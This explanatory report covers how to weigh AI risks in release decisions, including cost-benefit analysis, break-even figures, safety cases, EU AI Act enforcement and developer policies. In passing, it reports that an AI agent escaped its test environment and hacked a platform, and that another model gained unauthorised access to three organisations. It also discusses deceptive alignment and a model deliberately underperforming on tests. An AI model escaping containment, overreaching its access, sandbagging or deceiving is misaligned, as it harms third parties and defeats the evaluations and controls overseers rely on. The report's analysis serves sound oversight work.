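Here N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. If an event that costs $240 billion happens once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is $240 million a year.

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost. One scenario was a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose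 a similar exercise for AI.

The main objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, unlike a bomb in one city. The three reply that the damage may still resemble events that insurers know how to assess, since a cyberattack does much the same harm whether or not AI helped to plan it. This is a good reply for estimating damage, but it doesn't help with probability, which the Treasury's exercise does not ask insurers to estimate. The terrorism programme is therefore evidence that underwriters can price a described event, but not that they can judge how often such events will happen.

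A detailed scenario can also make the risk look too small, because the chance of a bomb at that corner on that morning is close to zero. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of all similar events, and someone has to decide which events count as similar. But detail can also correct exaggerated fears, because a vague catastrophe may seem likely until someone has to write down how each step would happen.

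### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare deaths with costs using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though this does not mean that anyone may kill a particular person for that amount. American agencies use a value of about $10 million in decisions on matters such as road safety.

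*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to human extinction. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Jones, a Stanford economist, points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

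How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that half, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Only people alive today count. If the country spends a share s of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

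risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and giving it up hurts more because people have less left to consume. Spending is optimal when the benefit of the last dollar equals the loss from giving it up. Jones finds that the optimal level is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In his 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third.

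These results are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, so the cost is four times the benefit. The error arises because Jones's equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

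Counting all ten years changes the baseline answer to zero. Jones puts the value of a life at 122 years of average consumption, after allowing for the delay and the years people will already have lived. The return on the first dollar is then:

ln 2 × 0.5% × 122 ≈ 0.42

Even the most effective dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. The next table compares the two versions and shows the results of tenfold changes in the risk and in the effect of spending.

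| Assumption | Optimal spending per year, Jones's equation | Optimal spending per year, counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (risk of 1%) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| Spending a tenth as effective | 0 | 0 |
| Spending ten times as effective | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

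With the full cost included, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If a risk of that size fell within the next decade, it would justify very large spending. A 1% risk would justify spending only if the spending reduced the risk by more than Jones assumes. The effect of spending is therefore as important as the size of the risk, and there is less evidence about it. If spending were ten times as effective, less than 3% of GDP would be enough, because cheap measures would remove most of the risk that spending can remove.

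In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones concludes, as he did in the draft, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. He told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right, but that depends on finding measures that work.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

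Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if future generations count for nothing. Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction matters mainly because of the huge number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many voters reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

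They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

This is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. Each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is therefore about 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1%, which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

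A programme that reduced this risk by a tenth would prevent 340,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. At $10 million per death prevented, the programme would be worth $3.4 trillion. If the true risk were a tenth as high and the programme still removed a tenth of it, the programme would be worth $340 billion. This supports Shulman and Thornley's point that the estimates often don't have to be precise, at least when a measure costs a few billion dollars.

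Their case is stronger for some catastrophes than others. The pandemic measures they discuss include better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, which would reduce deaths in an obvious way. AI contributes more than half of the 1%, but they call the AI estimates the most speculative, and there is less agreement about what would reduce that risk. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about possible measures because it is still uncertain how well those measures would work.

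### What must be true for a measure to be worth its cost

Analysts can avoid some of these unknowns with a break-even analysis, in which they start with the cost of a measure and calculate how much good it would have to do to justify that cost. The hospital's limit of 4.6% missed emergencies was a break-even figure. In October 2025, the research organisation RAND applied this logic to AI in a report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

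For a measure that prevents deaths, the condition is:

required fall in risk = cost / (people protected × value of a statistical life)

In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Over ten years, this comes to $1 trillion. The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance that they all die by 0.03 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.97%. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower that chance by about 0.011 points. To break even, it would have to work two and a half times as well as he assumes, which is quite possible, since nobody has measured the effect.

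The same method can test much more drastic measures. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), also for RAND, compares a future with AI that assists people and one with AI that acts autonomously. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about 118 times annual GDP. If safety were the only other benefit, giving up autonomous AI would have to lower the risk of all Americans dying by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

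Break-even figures show where two people disagree. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% can't justify that restriction by the American lives it would save, however well it works, but someone who puts the risk at 10% can if the restriction removes a quarter of it. Both might support the $1 trillion programme. A break-even figure doesn't show which of them is right, but when the size of the risk is impossible to estimate, it is often easier to judge whether the risk is above the break-even level.

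### Disagreement and the record of forecasters

Experts' estimates often lie on both sides of the break-even point. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his personal opinion that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*). Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that some experts' estimates are as low as the risk from asteroids, which she puts at about 1 in 20,000 a year for a local disaster with mass casualties. Spread over ten years, Hubinger's figure is about 200 times as high.

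Combining such estimates into one figure can hide disagreement. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 1.09%, and more than nine tenths of that mean comes from one person. The choice between the mean and the median may therefore determine whether a measure passes a cost-benefit test. Analysts can report the result under each expert's estimate as well as the combined figure.

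Nobody can check forecasts of extinction, but some forecasts of AI progress have been checked. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts from August 2021 of the best AI scores on four tests. By June 2022, two of the four scores were outside the range the forecasters considered 90% likely. If the ranges had been right and the tests independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5%. Four results are a small sample, but they suggest overconfidence. Progress also exceeded almost all expectations, and underestimating progress leads people to underestimate danger.

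Surveys of AI researchers also have problems. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers in one earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* lists other possible biases and quotes critics who think the survey Jones uses was designed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at estimating the probability of a disaster.

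A better test would score the same forecasters on many smaller events, such as serious cyberattacks or leaks of model weights. Testing low probabilities this way takes a long time. By the rule of three, about 300 forecasts of "1%" would have to pass without an event to show with 95% confidence that such events happen no more than 1% of the time. Even then, forecasters who predict ordinary incidents well might not do as well on an unprecedented one.

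### When extreme outcomes dominate

In many models, a small chance of enormous damage contributes more to the expected harm than all the likely outcomes together. Suppose experts' median estimate of the damage from an attack is $1 million, with a 90% chance that it lies between $100,000 and $10 million. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the damage by the same amount), the expected (average) damage is $2.7 million. If the experts become less certain and widen the range to between $10,000 and $100 million, the expected damage rises 19-fold to $50 million, even though their median estimate is unchanged.

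A sum like this may reflect the analyst's choice of curve more than any evidence. One remedy is to report how likely the damage is to exceed certain amounts, such as $10 million or $1 billion, so that readers can see how much of the average comes from extreme cases. Leaving those cases out would be worse, because it would mean assuming they can't happen.

Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the action with the best result under the worst plausible probabilities. This avoids picking a single probability, but someone still has to decide which probabilities are plausible. The downsides of reducing risk can also be deeply uncertain. Many measures that reduce risk also slow AI down, which may delay cures for diseases.

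Lost benefits are at least as hard to estimate as harms. Jones's slides describe an earlier model of his that estimates what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The acceptable risk is 33% if extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, but 2% or less if it loses value quickly. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, a risk of about 25% could be acceptable even if extra income loses value quickly. Different assumptions about income and medicine therefore lead to very different policies.

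Adding up the deaths of people alive today may also be the wrong way to value extinction, because it gives no weight to everyone who would have lived later. However, Chevalier shows that the United States spends far less on defence against asteroids than $10 million a life would justify. By her estimate, it spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk that an asteroid kills its population by 1.2 in 100,000, which implies a value of only $0.75 million per life. She suggests several reasons, including that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge and that other countries benefit without paying. This low spending suggests that governments may not pay what a cost-benefit model recommends, though it doesn't show that the lower value is right. The gap may be especially likely if a country that slows its own AI development expects others to continue.

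### Reviewing the choice not to act

American regulators already use cost-benefit analysis, but mostly on rules that an agency has proposed. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews the agency's calculations and may ask for changes. If no agency proposes a rule, the office has nothing to review. A rule that delayed the release of a dangerous model would therefore have to pass a cost-benefit review that isn't required for a decision to have no such rule.

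Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, considers this a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the mathematics, because catastrophes are more likely to result from government inaction than from a badly designed rule. Livermore argues that agencies neglect problems as well as regulate too much, particularly when courts, Congress and interest groups push them towards other work. This is a reply to the usual defence of the system, which is that agencies tend to regulate too much, so a review only has to restrain them.

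Livermore proposes that the office itself search for neglected risks and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, including research funding and new laws. There are precedents. Under George W. Bush, the office sent letters urging agencies to act on particular problems, and under Barack Obama it had them re-examine their existing rules. He adds that the office is already overstretched and would need more money.

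Such a review could also apply the break-even calculation to inaction. If the $1 trillion programme is worth its cost when it lowers the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points, a government that rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is assuming that it would lower the risk by less. Officials would then have to justify that assumption, just as an agency has to justify the benefits it expects from a new rule.

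## Combining the evidence in a release decision

The evidence on the hospital's appointment agent includes test scores, estimated savings and an invented price for a missed emergency. To reach a decision, the hospital also needs a rule for how much risk to accept. Organisations use four main rules, and the same evidence can lead to a different decision under each.

### Four rules, four answers

Under benefit-risk weighing, the hospital releases the agent if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. A risk threshold sets in advance a level of risk above which the hospital may not release the agent at all. The third rule is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The hospital must adopt every protection whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Precaution applies when serious or irreversible harm is plausible but the evidence is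 too poor to estimate it. The hospital then restricts the agent without waiting for proof of danger.

The first three rules can be written as formulas:

weighing: release if expected benefit > expected harm

threshold: release if upper estimate of risk ≤ limit

ALARP: add a protection unless its cost > D × the harm it prevents

D is larger than 1, so ALARP favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does.

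In the earlier example, the agent saves $7,200 a month and misses 4% of the ten monthly emergency calls, with a range of 2% to 8%. Receptionists miss 1%, so the agent adds 0.3 missed emergencies a month. Each missed emergency causes $20,000 of harm, so the extra harm is $6,000 a month. Suppose a nurse who reads the transcripts costs $9,000 a month and cuts the harm of each missed emergency to $5,000. The agent misses 0.4 emergencies a month in total, so the nurse prevents 0.4 × $15,000 = $6,000 of harm. Suppose also that the hospital's limit is 5% and it sets D at 3.

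| Rule | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Savings of $7,200 exceed the extra harm of $6,000 by $1,200 a month, and the nurse costs more than the harm prevented | Release without a nurse |
| Threshold | The top of the range is 8%, above the limit of 5% | Don't release yet |
| ALARP | The nurse's $9,000 is less than 3 × $6,000 | Release only with a nurse |
| Precaution | All 150 test callers were synthetic, and a death is irreversible | Take no live calls before testing on recordings of real ones |

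With more testing, the agent could meet the threshold. If the miss rate stayed at 4%, about 1,500 cases would narrow the range to 3–5%. ALARP would still require the nurse, because testing changes neither the nurse's pay nor the harm prevented. But that pay exceeds the agent's savings, so a hospital that followed ALARP would probably keep its receptionists. If the savings halved, weighing would also count against release. The other three rules would give the same answers, because they don't count savings.

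### The case for each rule

Weighing is the only one of the four that counts the harm of refusing a system. Suppose receptionists missed 10% of emergencies. An agent that missed 6% would make patients safer, but a 5% limit would exclude it. Positive risk balance for vehicles and the approval of medicines both rely on this kind of comparison. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, partly because some harms have no price. Another problem is that the organisation that wants to release the system often chooses the prices.

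A threshold is harder to adjust to suit the results, because the organisation sets it before it knows them. It also protects people who would bear the risk without sharing the benefit. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

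Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, because confirming it by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model has no parts with known, independent failure rates, so AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only ten vetted laboratories use. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they still recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now and erring on the side of safety.

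Some developers measure risk relative to earlier models or competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, because the baseline rises with each release.

ALARP gives a developer a reason to keep reducing risk after meeting a limit, and it requires more protections as they become cheaper. If software could do the nurse's work for $500 a month, the hospital would have to use it even if the agent had already passed every threshold. The rule is useful when nobody knows the total risk, because the hospital only has to estimate how much a protection would reduce it. English law has used the test of gross disproportion since a 1949 case about a miner's death.

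The ALARP test compares the cost of a protection with the harm it prevents, so an infinite harm would justify any cost. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest that ALARP also helps with existential catastrophes, whose severity can seem infinite, but analysts who use it for these risks still need a finite value for the harm.

Precaution makes most sense when a release is irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Suppose publication would bring $1 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of enabling $10 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $500 million on average. Suppose also that a six-month study would show whether publication would enable the harm, at a cost of $100 million in delayed benefits. The company would then have a 95% chance of publishing safely and gaining $900 million, and would otherwise not publish,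 so waiting is worth $855 million on average.

A careful cost-benefit analysis would include the option of waiting and give the same answer. Precaution therefore adds most to such an analysis when nobody can estimate the 5%. Critics object that delay also causes deaths and that a cautious regulator can always ask for more evidence. A regulator can partly answer them by stating in advance which results would end the restriction.

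Organisations can also combine a threshold with weighing. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) rates an aviation system as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, security, liability and efficiency. Designers may accept a tolerable rating in one area because of advantages in another, but an unacceptable rating works like a threshold. The framework excludes generative AI, which includes language models.

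### Safety cases

The hospital has to show that the evidence satisfies whichever rule it chooses. It can do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument Waymo bases each release on. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the makers of aircraft and cars now use them too.

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims. Each needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports it. A good case also records the doubts that remain. For the hospital's agent, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to book, move and cancel visits by telephone, with a nurse on duty. The hospital could support this with four smaller claims:

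| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few emergencies go unnoticed | The nurse catches most of those that the filter misses | 6 misses in 150 test calls; drills with planted emergencies | Vague wording may mislead both the filter and the nurse |
| Staff can reverse booking errors | The system holds each cancelled slot for 30 minutes | Timed, unannounced drills | Fewer staff work at night |
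| The agent can't act outside its task | The database enforces its permissions, whatever the model writes | Attempts to break the rules on a copy of the database | Someone may add a tool later |
| The case stays valid after release | Staff retest every change and review random calls | Test records and monthly error rates | The supplier may change the model without notice |

The argument column matters because evidence can be true without supporting the claim. Six misses in 150 synthetic calls are weak evidence about real callers unless synthetic and real callers describe emergencies in similar ways. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template because it gives no argument linking its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

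Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four claims and the claims are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four are true (0.95⁴). If the claims are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

### Objections to safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. Recent proposals mostly try to show that a finished model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards work. In other industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers judge an aircraft engine's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development as well as by its final test results.

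A safety case written at the end of development can become what critics call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers already believed. The best-known example involves a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and missed the fire hazard.

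Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two dangers: a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each danger, the developer would describe its controls during development, at release and afterwards. To reduce the weapons risk, for example, it might train the model to refuse requests for help making such weapons, then add safeguards because that training is imperfect. A named person would have to accept the remaining risk or fund more protection. Feakins and colleagues show where each piece of evidence belongs, but they don't specify how strong it has to be.

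Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that writing safety cases harms how developers think, and wants them to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk from the start. Their reply describes a good safety case, but a company that wants to release a model still has a reason to write a persuasive one. Asking outsiders to list the doubts about the case would reduce this problem.

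Even an honestly written safety case may create a false sense of safety, because it can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases were designed for mature technical systems and lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) traces much of the difficulty to general-purpose models' lack of an operating envelope, which is a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly.

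The hospital's agent has such an envelope, so a safety case suits it fairly well. A developer can make a safety case for the underlying model about one danger at a time, but several good cases would not show that the model as a whole is safe.

### How much testing to demand

Gathering more evidence takes time and money, and regulators can't demand an unlimited amount. Under the EU's principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), a policy forum in *Science*, applies these conditions to AI tests. Its two lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but write in a personal capacity.

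A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value. That burden counts for less if the company created it, for example by scheduling a launch too early to leave enough time for testing.

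Mougan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three evaluations:

| Evaluation | Task | Burden | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model sees the pieces of code that contain planted flaws | Low | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | The model works under realistic conditions on tasks from several stages of an attack | Higher, because testers must set up several systems | Shows where the model fails |
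| CyberGym | The model finds and exploits flaws from a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest | Gives the most realistic and statistically reliable results |

All three can be necessary, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. To balance value and burden, a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if the model does well on it or other evidence suggests a higher risk.

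A likelihood ratio, as used for the evidence threshold, shows why the tests should run in this order. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass the first test (invented figures). A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 0.99/0.60 = 1.65, so the tester needs a harder test. A failure divides those odds by 0.40/0.01 = 40, which may be enough to stop testing.

This saving depends on the failure being genuine, because a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly would avoid the harder evaluations. The first test would also save little effort with the strongest models of late 2026, since models of this kind have already broken into real organisations' systems.

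Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to compare the information from different tests, so regulators still have to use judgement. Precaution is also binding in EU law, and Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Proportionality therefore limits wasteful testing more than the total amount of testing.

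### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those with large effects across the market or society. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code from July 2025 describes one way to comply. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its text on an unofficial website.

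The code follows the threshold rule, but each company sets its own thresholds. For each major risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

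The company must also send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. These conditions resemble the doubts in a safety case. If one of them occurs, the company must update the report.

This test of acceptable risk does not include benefits, so a company can't use the code to argue that a cure for a disease makes an otherwise unacceptable risk acceptable. Benefits matter indirectly, because the code encourages protections that preserve a model's useful abilities and calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk.

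Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its first enforcement effort concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

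### What developers require of themselves

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies apply these thresholds differently. In the 2025 frameworks they reviewed, Meta used thresholds to decide when to halt development or release, while OpenAI and Anthropic used them to decide which protections to add. Many companies left out a safety margin.

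Anthropic has since moved away from fixed thresholds. Its first policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't provide those protections in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). In the first report, the company assesses a model's abilities and its own safeguards together. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

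Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The assessment had become more subjective than the company wanted. A fixed threshold gives little protection if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, but a flexible policy makes the public depend more on the judgement of a company that has a commercial interest in release.

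Some companies include benefits directly in their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims for its models' benefits to outweigh their downsides for the world at large. Meta's 2025 framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments. A company's estimate of its product's benefits needs as much outside scrutiny as its estimate of the risks.

### Who gathers the evidence

Developers know their models best but also profit from releasing them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk. In the same survey, 98% of experts considered such audits technically feasible.

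The EU code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that searched but found no qualified evaluator. After release, companies must also give evaluators free access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, so they can test what a model could do if someone removed its protections. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

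In autumn 2026, two developers went further and placed assessors inside their organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of the evaluator METR would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

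Such access can reveal evidence that a company has overlooked. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but examiners have legal powers, while METR's staff depend on an agreement with the company they assess. METR also works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both assessments.

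A group outside the company's management can also choose the reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Internal use is also a release

A company makes a release decision when it first lets its own staff or software use a model, even if no customer can. Both of the summer's incidents reached outside organisations before a decision about whether to sell the model could have protected them. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, but outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision than about how they decide on public releases.

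The law is less clear here as well. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the rules. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, companies agree not to develop a model with unacceptable risks or use one, even internally. But they do not have to complete the full assessment and send their report until they put the model on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before the AI Office saw a full report on it.

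An internal release needs its own conditions, such as which systems the model can reach, who monitors it and who can stop it. Ziosi and colleagues suggest learning from laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins, where safety rules apply long before anyone sells a product.

### Evidence for four decisions

The next table lists the evidence that four release decisions would need. It is this report's synthesis, not a legal or industry standard. In the table, the writing assistant only drafts text for a person to check, and the triage tool advises staff on how urgently a patient needs care.

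| Evidence | Writing assistant | Medical triage tool | Agent with payment rights | Model with catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Error rates on common tasks | Rate of missed emergencies in real cases, for each main patient group | Rate of wrong payments over repeated runs, including attempts to trick the agent | The most dangerous tasks it can complete when experts try to bring out its full ability |
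| Explanation | Little needed, because users can judge the text | Causes of missed emergencies, confirmed by changing the input | A log that links each payment to an instruction | Several kinds of evidence on whether it hides its abilities or aims |
| Control | The user edits the draft | Staff can overrule it in time, as shown in drills | Spending limits and delays that the model can't change | Tested containment and shutdown, secure weights and restricted access |
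| Record of use | Complaints and sampled drafts | Follow-up of patients, including those it called non-urgent | Losses per payment during a period with low limits | Near misses and internal use, since safe use says little about rare disasters |
| Estimate of benefit | Users' time saved, including time spent on corrections | Patient outcomes compared with current triage, ideally from a randomised trial | Savings minus losses, compared with staff who do the same work | Benefits beyond those of a safer model or a later release |
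| Main rule | Weighing | Threshold, then ALARP, then weighing | ALARP within a fixed loss limit | Threshold and ALARP, with precaution where nobody can estimate the risk |

The requirements depend more on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it than on how capable the system is. The same model could appear in all four columns. If the writing assistant were allowed to send emails, the user would no longer check every draft, and the evidence in the first column would not be enough.

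Strong control can make up for weak prediction. Suppose a company's bank limits its AI agent to $5,000 of payments a day, and staff check the account every morning. Whatever goes wrong inside the model, a failure can then cost little more than $5,000 before someone notices, so the company can afford to learn the error rate from real use. If the limit were raised to $1 million, the company would need much better evidence before the first payment.

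This approach doesn't work for the last column if a single failure could be catastrophic. The developer can instead limit access to vetted users and expand it gradually, which the EU code lists as a possible protection. Each expansion should depend on evidence about the risk it adds. A year without misuse by 50 vetted laboratories is poor evidence about what would happen if anyone could download the model.
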